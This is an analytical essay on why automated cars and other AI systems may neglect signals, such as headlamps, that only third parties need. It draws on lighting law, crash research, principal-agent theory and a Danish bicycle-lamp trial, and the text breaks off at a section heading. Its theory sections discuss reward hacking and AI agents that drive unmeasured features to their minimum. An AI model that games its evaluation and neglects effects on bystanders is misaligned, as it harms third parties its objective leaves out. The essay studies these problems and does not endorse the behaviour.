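# Why capable AI systems may neglect signals that only other people need

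## Seeing and being seen: what vehicle lights do, and for whom

Headlamps let the driver see the road and whatever is on it, and they let everyone else see that a vehicle is coming. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2018), a proposal from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes letting the driver see ahead as their primary function and mentions only in a parenthesis that they also help make the vehicle noticeable.

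With a human driver, it hardly matters whether seeing or being seen ranks first. Someone who sets off down an unlit road with the headlamps off notices at once because the road is dark. Turning them on also makes the car visible to a cyclist round the next bend, even if the driver never thinks about cyclists. An automated vehicle that steers by laser can find its way in the dark, so something other than its own need to see must ensure that its headlamps are on for the cyclist.

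A *signal* is a light, sound, movement or text that informs someone else, whether or not the sender also uses it. An *agent* is any person or machine that acts, and a *third party* is a person, other than the agent's user or operator, whom the agent's actions affect. Pedestrians and other drivers are third parties to a passing car, so its headlamp beam is a signal to them even when the driver switches it on only to see.

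Headlights help oncoming drivers notice a car, but their glare can make it harder for those drivers to see. Cars therefore have a lower beam for meeting or following other vehicles and an upper beam for empty roads. When NHTSA asked the public about glare in 2001, it received more than 5,000 comments.

### Which lamp serves whom

Vehicle law already keeps the two jobs apart. UNECE's *Regulation No 48* (2016), a rule of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe on how manufacturers fit lamps to vehicles, distinguishes a "lighting function" from a "light-signalling function". Light with a lighting function falls on the road and on objects in the vehicle's path. Light with a signalling function gives other road users information about the vehicle's presence, identity or change of movement. The American counterpart is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 108; Lamps, reflective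 devices, and associated equipment*, whose stated purpose has the same two halves: adequate illumination of the roadway, and vehicles whose presence and signals other people can perceive. Going by the definitions in the two rules, the main lamps on a car divide up like this:

| Lamp | What the light does | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Headlamps | Light the road, near (lower beam) or far (upper beam) | The driver, and other people as a by-product |
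| Front fog lamps | Light the road ahead in fog | Mainly the driver |
| Reversing lamps | Light the road behind and warn that the car is backing up | The driver and people behind |
| Tail lamps | Mark the rear of the car | People behind |
| Brake lamps | Show that the car is slowing | People behind |
| Turn signals | Show which way the driver means to go | People all round the car |
| Rear fog lamps | Make the car easier to see from behind in dense fog | People behind |
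| Daytime running lights | Make the car easier to notice by day | People ahead and to the front sides |

Most of these lamps don't help the driver see. A person in the front seat cannot see the car's own brake lamps and may drive for weeks with a dead one. Cars have long had lamps that only signal to other people, so something other than the driver's need for light has kept them working. For brake lamps, part of the reason is that the pedal switches them on automatically. Drivers have to switch on turn signals deliberately each time. Headlamps are unusual because the light that drivers want for themselves also makes the car visible to other people.

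### Why people miss a vehicle in plain view

Rumar (2003), in *Functional Requirements for Daytime Running Lights*, a review for the University of Michigan, defends the use of vehicle lights in daylight on the grounds that late detection is the basic driver error. The usual objection is that anyone who cannot see a bus by day should not hold a licence, but about half of all vehicle crashes happen by day, and road users most often explain a collision with some version of "I saw him too late". In-depth crash studies support this explanation. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, one road user noticed the other late or not at all in 50% of daytime crashes, and in 80% of daytime crashes at intersections.

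*Conspicuity* here means how readily people notice an object they are not looking for. *Can you see me?*, from the British transport research laboratory TRL, uses the word more broadly and calls this kind "attention" conspicuity. Its "search" conspicuity is how easily someone finds an object while deliberately looking for it, and its "cognitive" conspicuity is how far people expect the object to be there at all. People are very good at spotting even faint things where they expect them, so a lamp is most useful when the car comes from somewhere they don't expect.

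Lights help people notice even something as large as a car. Rumar's explanation is that the edge of the human visual field responds strongly to motion, and an approaching car shows very little of it. The observer cannot see the wheels turn, and the car's image grows slowly. An object of width *w* at distance *d*, approaching at speed *v*, appears to widen at roughly *wv/d²* radians per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide, 200 metres away and travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, that is about 0.06 degrees per second. At 100 metres the rate is four times as high, but by then the car is four seconds away.

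Drivers can also look straight at a vehicle and not notice it. Psychologists call it *inattentional blindness* when people miss something in full view because their attention is elsewhere. Ekroll, Svalebjørg and colleagues (2021), in *The illusion of absence*, point out that people are unaware of this blindness, which is why the other vehicle seems to have come out of nowhere. Expectation plays a part. *Drivers’ Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* describes an experiment with film clips in which experienced car drivers looked at an oncoming motorcycle for much less time than novices or drivers who also ride motorcycles. One possible explanation is that the experienced drivers did not expect a motorcycle and looked away before they had registered it.

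Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, measured the failure directly. They put drivers in a real car inside a projection dome and had them drive up to a crossroads with one vehicle approaching from each side. In the first of three experiments, the screen sometimes went white as the driver reached the junction, and the driver then had to name both vehicles and point to where they had been. The thirty drivers left out a vehicle on 20 of 270 such trials, and 14 of those 20 vehicles were motorcycles. Across the three experiments, drivers failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 13% to 18% of occasions, often after looking right at it, and sometimes while pulling out in front of it. They were more likely to miss it in their report the more they had turned their heads between seeing it and the test, but how long they had looked at it made no difference. Robbins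 and colleagues suspect that short-term memory is involved as well as attention. If they are right, better lights can solve only part of the problem, since a brighter light helps a driver notice a vehicle but may not help the driver remember it after looking elsewhere.

Still, lamps do attract notice. In a Swedish road test that Rumar describes, people driving on rural roads said aloud what had made them detect each oncoming car. They rarely named colour and most often named contrast in brightness, but whenever the oncoming car had its low beams on, they named the lamps. In a follow-up with photographs of cars in different colours against forest, field and road, people detected cars with lit headlamps fastest, even though a lamp in a photograph is far dimmer than a real one. People who know their attention is being studied do better than people on an ordinary drive, so the absolute figures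 from such tests mean little, but Rumar thinks the ranking holds.

### Lamps for daylight

*Daytime running lights* (DRL) are front lamps used in daylight to help other people notice the vehicle, not to help its driver see. The Code of Federal Regulations describes them as steady-burning lamps for use "when the regular headlamps are not required for driving". Many countries let the ordinary low beam serve as a DRL, and some manufacturers run the high beam at reduced power. Dedicated DRL are limited in intensity to prevent glare. The UN rule in force when Rumar wrote set a minimum of 400 candela (the unit of luminous intensity) straight ahead and a maximum of 800 in any direction. DRL are no substitute for headlamps at dusk or in fog, partly because the tail lamps may be off while the DRL are on. Rumar's rule of thumb for failing daylight is that the headlamps should be on once the driver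 needs the dashboard lit to read it.

The practice of driving with low beams on by day began in the United States in the early 1960s, when companies had their drivers do it to publicize safety campaigns. The idea that the lights might also prevent crashes probably dates from a Texas campaign of 1961, and the Greyhound bus company lit its fleet for both reasons. Mixing the two purposes affected the choice of lamp. The *Indianapolis Star* newspaper promoted a single 21-candela lamp in the middle of the car's front, which was enough to show support for a campaign but much too weak to be noticed in peripheral vision in daylight. In the Soviet Union, only army vehicles, which were painted in camouflage, were allowed to use headlights by day, and Rumar paid 5 roubles in fines for driving there with low beams on in 1966.

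Finland was the first Nordic country to require daytime lights, in 1972, on rural roads in winter. Sources disagree about when it extended the rule to the whole year. Rumar's 2003 review gives 1977, while Williams and Lancaster's *The Prospects of Daytime Running Lights for Reducing Vehicle Crashes* puts it a decade after the first law. Sweden had recommended daytime lights for years, and had used them as a reminder to drivers when its traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right in 1967. Rumar's *Daylight Running Lights in Sweden* describes the field studies that led to the Swedish law of 1 October 1977. Norway required automatic lights on new cars from 1985 and lights on every car from 1988. Iceland followed in 1988 and Denmark in 1990, and Canada required automatic daytime running lights on vehicles built after 1 December 1989.

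Latitude explains much of the Nordic lead, because lamps stand out better against a dim background and northern drivers spend more of the day in dim light. At noon in December, daylight is about five times as strong at 40° north (Madrid, Washington) as at 60° north (Oslo, Helsinki). In June, twilight lasts about 65 minutes at 40° north and 215 minutes at 60° north.

Before these laws, many drivers were reluctant to use daytime lights, and that reluctance bears directly on automated vehicles. When daytime lights were only a recommendation in Sweden, about 15% of drivers used them in full daylight, according to an estimate in Rumar. Those who did not use them reasoned that the lights were unnecessary in broad daylight, wore out the bulbs and were easy to leave on by mistake, and that "I can see anyway". Other Swedish counts from the mid-1970s were higher, at around half of cars in good light,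 but they also show use rising as the light faded. Just over 50% of cars had low beams on at 1,000 lux (a dull day), and more than 90% did at 100 lux. This fits the idea that people turn on their lights when they themselves need to see, but it does not prove it, because a car is also harder for others to see in poor light, and a considerate driver would do the same.

The United States, where the practice started, never required it. According to Williams and Lancaster, NHTSA abandoned a rulemaking in 1988, partly because car makers "tended to oppose" the proposal, and some state lighting laws unintentionally prohibited DRL until the agency overrode them in 1993. Today's federal standard allows manufacturers to wire a pair of front lamps as DRL but does not require them to.

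### A driver that does not need the light

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is hardware and software that do the whole task of driving without a person watching the road. Its cameras need light from elsewhere, which at night means street lamps or the car's own headlamps. *Lidar* works in the dark because it measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. These pulses are usually infrared, so pedestrians can't see them. Ford has driven a lidar-guided test car at night with its headlamps off. Most automated cars also carry cameras, and some rely on them almost entirely, so headlamps are still useful to these cars, but designers can now choose whether a vehicle needs visible light to drive.

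Regulators have begun to ask which equipment such a vehicle can do without. NHTSA has published four volumes of research on the difficulties that vehicles with an ADS may have in showing that they conform to its standards. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed to drop its requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosters on ADS vehicles without manual controls, since there the equipment no longer meets the same safety need. For wipers the reasoning is sound, because a wiper serves the person looking out. Applied to headlamps, it would account for one of their two jobs and miss the other. (NHTSA is dealing with lamps separately, in a draft that Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, describes.)

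Designers could make the same mistake inside the software, where it would be harder to spot. An AI system's *objective* is the quantity its training or programming drives it to maximise, such as the number of trips it completes on time without a collision. If the system steers equally well with the lamps on or off, nothing in its training favours keeping them lit or reporting a dead bulb, unless the effect on other people somehow feeds back into that quantity.

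DRL are a useful test of that question because human drivers have been in roughly this position for decades. The lamp doesn't improve the driver's own view, so something else must have kept it on. Drivers also barely feel its effect. Rumar argues that people with better brakes feel safer and may drive faster as a result, whereas DRL give no such feedback. The test is too easy in one respect, because a driver whom others notice in time is also less likely to be hit. Many Swedish drivers left DRL off despite this benefit, and they would have had even less reason to use a signal that helped only other people.

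## Theory: how an objective can leave out a signal that others need

Swedish drivers who left their lights off in the daytime in the 1970s reasoned that they could see anyway. They were right about their own view of the road, but whether that justified driving unlit depends on what other benefits the lights had, and for whom. A small model helps to work this out. It applies to software as well as people, provided the software chooses its actions by their effect on some quantity.

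### When a sender keeps its lamp on

Suppose that a signal costs its sender *c* in electricity, wear and maintenance. The *own-vision benefit*, *v*, is the value to the sender of perceiving better. The *own-safety benefit*, *s*, is the value to the sender of being noticed by others, who then avoid hitting it. The *benefit to others*, *e*, goes entirely to third parties.

A sender who considers only its own costs and benefits signals when *v + s > c*. Everyone together gains from the signal when *v + s + e > c*. Neglect happens in the gap between these conditions, where the sender saves something by switching off and other people lose more than it saves:

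*v + s < c < v + s + e*

Economists call *e* an *externality*, a cost or benefit to people who have no part in the decision that causes it. Pollution is the usual example of a harmful one. A headlamp both warns and dazzles other people, so *e* here is the value of the warning minus the harm from glare.

The numbers in this table are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Sender | Cost | Own vision | Own safety | Others | Sender's benefit | Everyone's benefit | Lamp |
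|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver at night | 1 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 23 | 29 | On |
| Car that steers by laser | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | On |
| The same car, once it avoids most crashes unaided | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Off |

The human driver gains 23 from the lamp and gives up 1 to run it, so the driver will use it without having to think about cyclists. A car that can find its way in the dark loses the own-vision benefit, by far the largest number in the table, but it won't necessarily drive with its lamp off, because being noticed is still worth 3 to it. A much smaller further change turns the lamp off. If the car gets so good at avoiding crashes by itself that being noticed adds only 0.5 to its safety, it gains less from the lamp than the 1 it gives up to run it. The lamp's total benefit is still 6.5, but switching it off leaves the car 0.5 better off and other people 6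 worse off.

Being seen protects the sender, and for most vehicles on the road today that may be reason enough to signal. A car that others fail to notice can be hit, which may injure its passengers and cost its owner money. Any objective that penalises the car's own collisions therefore gives it some reason to stay visible. But this reason weakens as the car gets better at avoiding people who haven't seen it, and it is also weak where the harm falls mostly on the other party. A collision with a pedestrian does little damage to a van, and a driverless delivery van has nobody inside to protect.

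If a system learns in a simulation where pedestrians have perfect eyesight, the lamp never prevents a simulated crash, so its benefit to the system's own safety is zero during training, whatever it may be on a real street. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) lists mismatches of this general kind, between a simulator and the world, among the reasons why AI systems do unwanted things after release.

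The example makes the questionable assumption that the benefit to others stays at 6 while the own-safety benefit falls. A car that brakes in time for everyone also protects pedestrians, who then need the lamp less. If the benefit to others shrinks in the same proportion, from 6 to 1, the lamp is worth 1.5 in total against a cost of 1, so switching it off is still a mistake, but a small one. How far the benefit shrinks depends on what people use the light for. Brakes cannot save a cyclist who pulls out three metres ahead of the bumper, and they do not help an oncoming driver judge whether there is room to overtake.

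Designers can bring the lamp back on by giving other people's benefit a small weight *w* in the objective, so that the sender signals when *v + s + we > c*. With the numbers in the last row of the table, the weight must exceed only one twelfth. An agent that values a stranger's benefit at a tenth of its own keeps the lamp lit, since 0.5 + 0.6 is more than 1.

A signal can persist if sending it has no downside for the sender (*c* = 0). Even the slightest benefit to the sender's own safety then keeps it on. If the sender gets no benefit either, the objective is the same with the signal on or off, and the outcome depends on whether the signal was on at the start. For example, a lamp that already comes on with the motor will stay on. But the objective gives no reason to keep it, so a later change that gives it even a tiny downside, such as an effort to save battery, can remove it.

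A signal is therefore neglected only when sending it takes effort or resources, the sender benefits too little to justify them, other people are worse off without it, and no law, habit or built-in mechanism keeps it going anyway.

### A lamp that nobody checks

In the cases so far, a lamp has gone dark because the sender had no reason to choose it. A lamp that the sender has chosen can also go dark because its bulb fails. A driver soon notices a dead headlamp, but not a dead tail lamp.

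This matters for the middle row of the table. A car that steers by laser doesn't need headlamps to see, but it still has reason to switch them on. However, the inequality leaves out that drivers who needed the light also noticed when a headlamp failed. A car that steers by laser doesn't notice, just as a human driver doesn't notice a failed tail lamp, because it doesn't need the light to see. Its software can send the right command every evening and never receive any evidence that the lamp is dark.

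Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bulb lasts five years on average. If the driver notices the failure and replaces the bulb within a week, the lamp is dark about 0.4% of the time. If the same driver, with the same bulb and the same intentions, learns of the failure only at a yearly inspection, the lamp stays dark for half a year on average after each failure, or about 9% of the time.

A system may neglect a signal because its objective omits other people's safety or because it can't detect that the signal has failed, and the two causes need different fixes. Adding other people's safety to the objective can make a driverless car switch on its headlamps, but doesn't let it detect a dead bulb. A circuit can report dead bulbs, but this helps only if the software gives the report weight. When police in San Francisco stopped a driverless Cruise car in 2022 for driving at night without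 headlamps, they couldn't tell from the unlit lamps alone which cause was responsible.

Saisubramanian and colleagues separate the same two things in their classification of unwanted effects. One category is observability, which is whether the agent's sensors can detect the effect. They add that an agent can detect an effect without recognising it as a problem. For example, a robot may register that it has scratched a wall but have no information that anybody minds. Another category is whether the effect stops the agent from finishing its task. A dead tail lamp, for instance, doesn't stop a car from reaching its destination. Effects that don't interfere with the task are harder for designers to foresee.

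### What happens to features that the objective omits

In the lamp model, the sender makes one yes-or-no choice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about an agent that can keep adjusting the world indefinitely.

They describe the world by a list of *L* features that people value, such as safety, speed or quiet. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up some shared resource, so the total is limited. In their notation, a state is possible only if *C ≤ 0*, where *C* rises whenever any feature rises. Each feature also has a minimum value. The designers give the agent an objective that mentions only *J* of the features, with *J* smaller than *L*, and the agent increases that objective as far as it can. Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every unmentioned feature ends up at its minimum.

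The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent's best state leaves some unmentioned feature above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly would free some of the resource, which the agent could use to increase a feature that the objective does mention. This would raise the objective, so the original state was not the best one.

Suppose a delivery van has 100 units of energy to divide between deliveries and its lights, and its objective counts only deliveries. If it starts with 90 units on deliveries and 10 on the lights, each unit moved from the lights to deliveries raises the score, until the split is 100 and 0. Darkness itself doesn't raise the score. The lights lose their energy because they are the only other use for it, and dimming them doesn't lower the score.

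Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four valued features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split puts each feature at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two features cannot fall below zero, those two fall to zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7 each, and the total drops to about 14. In their simulation, overall value rises at first, because the early gains in revenue and engagement take little away from the other two features. Someone who checked the system at that stage would conclude that it was working, but overall value later declines.

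A second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned feature must be able to fall low enough. Full optimisation then ends below whatever level of value one names. This result doesn't apply to a lamp, because a lamp cannot get darker than off. With the invented figures above, the total loss across everyone cannot exceed 5.5.

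The first theorem carries over on three conditions, each of which can fail for a real lamp. First, the signal must compete for something scarce. A lamp draws very little power compared with a motor, but any draw is enough. The condition fails for a signal that uses no resources, because turning it off frees nothing. Second, the agent must optimise completely. A real training process that stops early or has noisy measurements may never find a saving as small as a lamp's power. Third, the unmentioned feature must not help to produce a mentioned one, because otherwise lowering it would reduce the score. A human driver's headlamps fail this condition. People drive badly in the dark, so a driver rewarded only for arriving would still turn them on.

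Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their first theorem unsurprising and note that the state it predicts may not be bad. They offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every feature the objective omits unchanged, so that improving the others can only do good, although they concede that this is hard when the omitted features are many and nobody has listed them. The second is for people to keep revising the objective as they watch what happens. In the model, those people see the whole state of the world at each step. On the road, someone first has to notice that the lamp is out, so the problem of the unchecked bulb remains.

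### Paying for what can be measured

Economists study this as a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party (the principal, such as an employer) wants work from another (the agent) and must choose what to reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers agents who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

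Whether the critics are right depends on how the tasks interact. Two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, for instance because both take time from the same day. They are *complements* if effort on one makes the other easier. For an agent who does some of both tasks, and a measured task that the employer can measure without error, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

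*α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂*

Here *B₁* is the value to the employer of a little more of the measured task, and *B₂* is the same for the unmeasured task. *C₁₂* is how much effort on one task raises the cost of a little more effort on the other, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. *C₂₂* is how steeply the cost of the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. With invented values of 4 for *B₁*, 6 for *B₂* and 1 for *C₂₂*, the best reward for the measured task is 4 if the tasks don't interact, 1 if *C₁₂* is 0.5, and 7 if *C₁₂* is −0.5. If the tasks compete strongly enough, the best reward is negative, so the employer does best to discourage the measured task even though it is useful in itself.

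For a human driver, driving and lighting the headlamps are complements, because light makes driving easier. A reward for arriving safely therefore also gets the lamps lit, even though lighting them isn't rewarded directly, and a stronger reward does so more reliably. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar by-product in a small simulated world, where an agent was rewarded only for reaching a goal quickly. The agent freed a trapped person in about 99% of runs when breaking the container lay on its shortest route, and in practically none when the rescue took a detour. A car that steers by lidar doesn't need light to drive, so driving and lighting the lamps are at best unrelated, and if they share a battery or a maintenance budget they become weak substitutes.

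Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when an essential task goes unmeasured, it can be best to pay a flat wage with no bonuses. They use this to explain why home improvement contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The householder cannot easily measure care and courtesy, and a bonus for speed would lead the contractor to neglect them. The advice depends on people doing some work without any incentive. In the model, workers enjoy effort up to a point, and within that range they don't mind how they divide it, so they follow the employer's wishes. Something similar may explain why some Swedes lit their lamps in full daylight when this was only recommended.

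Software has no such goodwill unless its training instills it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument to AI and allow for the possibility that an AI has some goodwill. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among many qualities of its work, and its designers evaluate only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' real priorities, which the agent may have partly absorbed. An unevaluated quality that matters to the designers by an amount *w* gets an effective weight of only (1 − λ)*w*. Evaluated qualities get additional weight on top of this, and Wang and Huang prove that the unevaluated ones receive less effort than they should.

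That is a milder conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, in which omitted features fall to their minimum, because the agent here has absorbed part of the designers' priorities. Since a lamp is either on or off, giving it too little weight may do no harm or may do all the harm at once. If we apply this scheme to the last row of the table and leave the own-safety benefit at 0.5, the lamp is worth 1.1 to the agent at λ = 0.9 and stays on. At λ = 0.95 it is worth 0.8 and goes off. Two systems with very similar training could therefore behave quite differently at dusk.

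Wang and Huang also allow that some unevaluated qualities improve along with evaluated ones. For example, a human driver needs headlamps to see the road, and the same headlamps make the car visible to others. Wang and Huang argue that this reduces the problem but does not remove it, because some qualities will always be only loosely connected to anything the designers evaluate.

They expect the gap to widen as agents gain tools, since each pair of tools may bring a new way for the work to go well or badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 100 tools give 5,050, while the budget for evaluation seldom grows that fast. Some of those qualities will be signals to other people, such as whether an agent that moved a shared file left a note about its new location. This count probably overstates the problem, though, because it assumes every pair must be evaluated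 separately. One general requirement, such as telling people about any change to something they share, would cover many pairs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also look at how an employer should divide tasks into jobs. They find it best to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest, so that strong rewards for the easily measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others. For a car, this suggests leaving the lamps out of the driving system's job and giving them to a separate circuit that does nothing else.

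### Effects on what other people know

AI researchers usually call this sort of harm a *negative side effect*. Saisubramanian and colleagues define it as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. In their example, an automated car that designers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. That is the best thing to do if the objective is short travel time. The idea goes back at least to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* quotes. They observed that designers who write an objective for a task usually mean the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

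An unlit lamp does harm through what someone fails to find out. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) introduced the term *epistemic side effect* for cases where an agent changes what others know or believe and its objective didn't specify that change. The result can be a false belief, ignorance (a robot puts things where nobody will look for them), or even a true belief that leads someone into trouble. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle may kill a cyclist because its driver, human or machine, doesn't know the cyclist is there. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, foresee a similar effect when AI agents reorganise archives and so influence which knowledge people can still find and read.

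Klassen and colleagues explain that objectives easily miss such effects because common reward functions depend on the state of the environment, not on anyone's beliefs. A designer can write down where the car is and whether it has touched anything, but what a pedestrian has noticed is harder to specify because it is in the pedestrian's head.

One of their experiments tests a signal that only the human needs. The floor of a simulated kitchen is wet, and the human can't see this, but a "Wet Floor" sign stands in the middle of the room. The robot has a meal to cook, and its shortest path knocks the sign over. The robot loses 2 points if it goes around. If the sign falls, the human walks on, slips and loses 10. In terms of the lamp model, preserving the signal takes 2 points from the sender, brings it no benefit and saves others 10, so a robot with only its own reward should neglect the sign,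 and it did. When the researchers added the human's expected future return to the robot's reward, the robot took the longer path. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues had developed this approach for physical side effects in *Be Considerate* (2022).

In the experiment's third condition, the robot's reward again included the human's return at the same weight, but the calculation assumed that the human could see everything. This robot also knocked over the sign. If the human can already see that the floor is wet, the sign adds nothing, and going around it only loses 2 points. An objective can therefore give other people plenty of weight and still leave out signals they need, if the system wrongly models what they can perceive. Similarly, a car that had the exact position of every pedestrian within range, and assumed that they had its exact position too, would calculate no benefit from using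 its headlamps.

These were toy experiments. Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible behaviours by hand, and the human acted only after the robot had finished, whereas a headlamp has to inform people while the car is moving. Whether the robot has a reason to provide a signal also depends on what the outcome is compared with. In one variant they describe, the robot gets no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start. That variant still protects a sign that is already standing, but it gives the robot no reason to put one up. A dark moving car leaves a cyclist worse off than either a lit car or a car that never left the garage would. But a lamp on a parked car warns people of a hazard that was already there, so it could fall outside the variant's protection.

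### What designers put into a driving objective

How likely designers are to leave lamps out of an objective depends on how they build it. Much of the published research uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the reward terms for driving into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision and zero otherwise, so a scrape in a car park counts the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Many designs leave out comfort entirely, even though it matters to the customers riding in the car. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) likewise found that the most common terms were collisions for safety and speed for efficiency.

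*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers eight checks for finding faults in a reward function. One is for missing attributes, because an outcome left out of the reward function has no effect on the reward. The paper's list of people with a stake in how a car drives includes nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents. However, adding a term for each of them can cause problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends including only the necessary attributes, because extra terms make a reward harder to tune and can give the learner conflicting incentives. This is sound engineering advice, but it means that a designer may leave out a term that benefits other people for much the same reason that the car leaves its lamp off, since including the term makes the designer's own job harder.

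These are research systems, so none of this proves that cars on sale will neglect their lamps. A manufacturer can wire the lamps directly to a light sensor, so that no learning system controls them.

Many driving systems also learn by copying recordings of human drivers, who use their lights. Such a system can learn to signal even if signaling doesn't benefit it, and this may be the most common way for a signal to outlive its usefulness to the sender. But the system can copy only what the recordings contain. If they include steering, speed and braking but not the position of the light switch, it can't learn from them when to use the lights. If they do include the switch, the system also learns human lapses, such as many Swedish drivers' habit of leaving their lights off by day. Copying the use of the switch also doesn't teach the system to react as a driver would to a dim road when a bulb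 has failed. Finally, developers may go on to train the system with a reward. If using the lights lowers that reward and never raises it, the training gives the system no reason to keep using them.

Another reply is that an objective can take other people into account by counting every crash, including those in which only other people get hurt. Even the crude collision penalty does this in part, because it applies whether the car or the pedestrian is harmed more. If 4 of the 6 units of benefit to others in the lamp example come from preventing crashes with this car, and 2 from everything else, then an objective that counts those crashes in full gives the lamp a value of 4.5. That is well above the 1 unit subtracted for keeping it on, so the lamp stays on.

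Wang and Huang doubt that a single overall score can do this job, because one number gives an agent only one dimension of feedback. Their argument fails as it stands, because their own measure of what the designers want is a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities. An agent rewarded by exactly that sum would divide its effort as the designers wished. The reward needs to change when the lamp goes out, whether it consists of one score or several.

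A crash count misses some of what a signal does. If a car turns off before a crossing without signalling, a pedestrian may spend ten seconds waiting for it unnecessarily, but nobody is hurt. The count can also miss crashes, as when a driver swerves around an unlit car and hits a third vehicle after the unlit car has gone. And even a system whose objective includes other people's injuries can misjudge what would prevent them, as the kitchen robot did.

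A system may learn little about its lamps even from a complete count, because crashes are rare. If a lamp reduces crashes from 10 to 9 per million trips, telling that difference from chance, by the usual standard of two standard errors, would take about 76 million trips with the lamp on and as many with it off. A system will probably never discover the lamp's effect from its own crashes, though a designer who already knows the effect can put that knowledge in by hand.

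## Controlled experiments: does being more conspicuous prevent crashes?

To put the value of a lamp into a car's objective by hand, a designer needs to know how many crashes the lamp prevents. Comparing cars with and without daytime lights is unreliable, because the two groups may also differ in age, brakes and drivers. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign the lamp at random, so any difference between the groups should come from the lamp or from luck. Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark have run three such trials, all with cyclists.

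A bicycle lamp in daylight doesn't help the cyclist see, so it is a fair stand-in for a car's daytime running light. The size of its effect on crashes may not carry over to cars, because a cyclist is much harder to notice than a car and so has more to gain from a light.

### Bicycle lights in Odense

In November 2004, 1,845 cyclists in the Danish city of Odense began a year of riding with lamps that flashed whenever their wheels turned. Magnets on the spokes powered the lamps, so they needed no batteries and riders could not forget to switch them on. *Safety effects of permanent running lights for bicycles* (Madsen, Andersen and Lahrmann, 2013) compared these riders with 2,000 others who would get the same lamps only after the year ended. Both groups came from 11,800 volunteers. The researchers drew lots by household so that children could take part, and the two groups were very similar in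 age, sex, car ownership and how often they cycled. The lamps were far from ideal because they went dark when the bicycle stopped at a junction and sat at most 40 centimetres above the ground.

Danish police record only about 6% of injured cyclists, so the researchers emailed all the participants every two months, asking them to report their crashes. About 86% answered all six times, and the analysis uses only their reports. The main outcome was the number of *multi-party crashes*, those involving another road user, because these are the ones a lamp could prevent. Riders with lamps reported 18 such crashes in which they got hurt, over 19,104 months of participation. Riders without lamps reported 50 over 20,568 months. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *rate ratio* of 0.39, where 1 would mean no effect, so riders with lamps had 61% fewer of these crashes per month.

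That effect is surprisingly large for a small lamp near the ground, and another result from the same trial casts doubt on it. Riders with the lamps also reported 27% fewer injuries in solo crashes (51 against 75), though a lamp cannot prevent crashes such as skidding on ice. Madsen and colleagues conclude that these riders probably did not report all their crashes. The riders knew which group they were in and were very fond of the lamps, because they no longer had to buy batteries or worry about police stopping them for riding without lights.

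Solo crashes can therefore be used to check the reporting. If lamps have no effect on them, their ratio of 0.73 measures how much less the lit riders reported. Madsen and colleagues multiplied the other group's 50 multi-party crashes by 0.73, giving 36.6. This raised the ratio from 0.39 to 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of ratios that fit the data) of 0.31 to 0.91. The lamps would then have prevented 47% of multi-party injury crashes. For all injury crashes, the corrected reduction was 19%. Chance could explain that reduction, because the interval for its ratio, 0.61 to 1.09, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe it in their abstract as a significant improvement.

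### The yellow jacket

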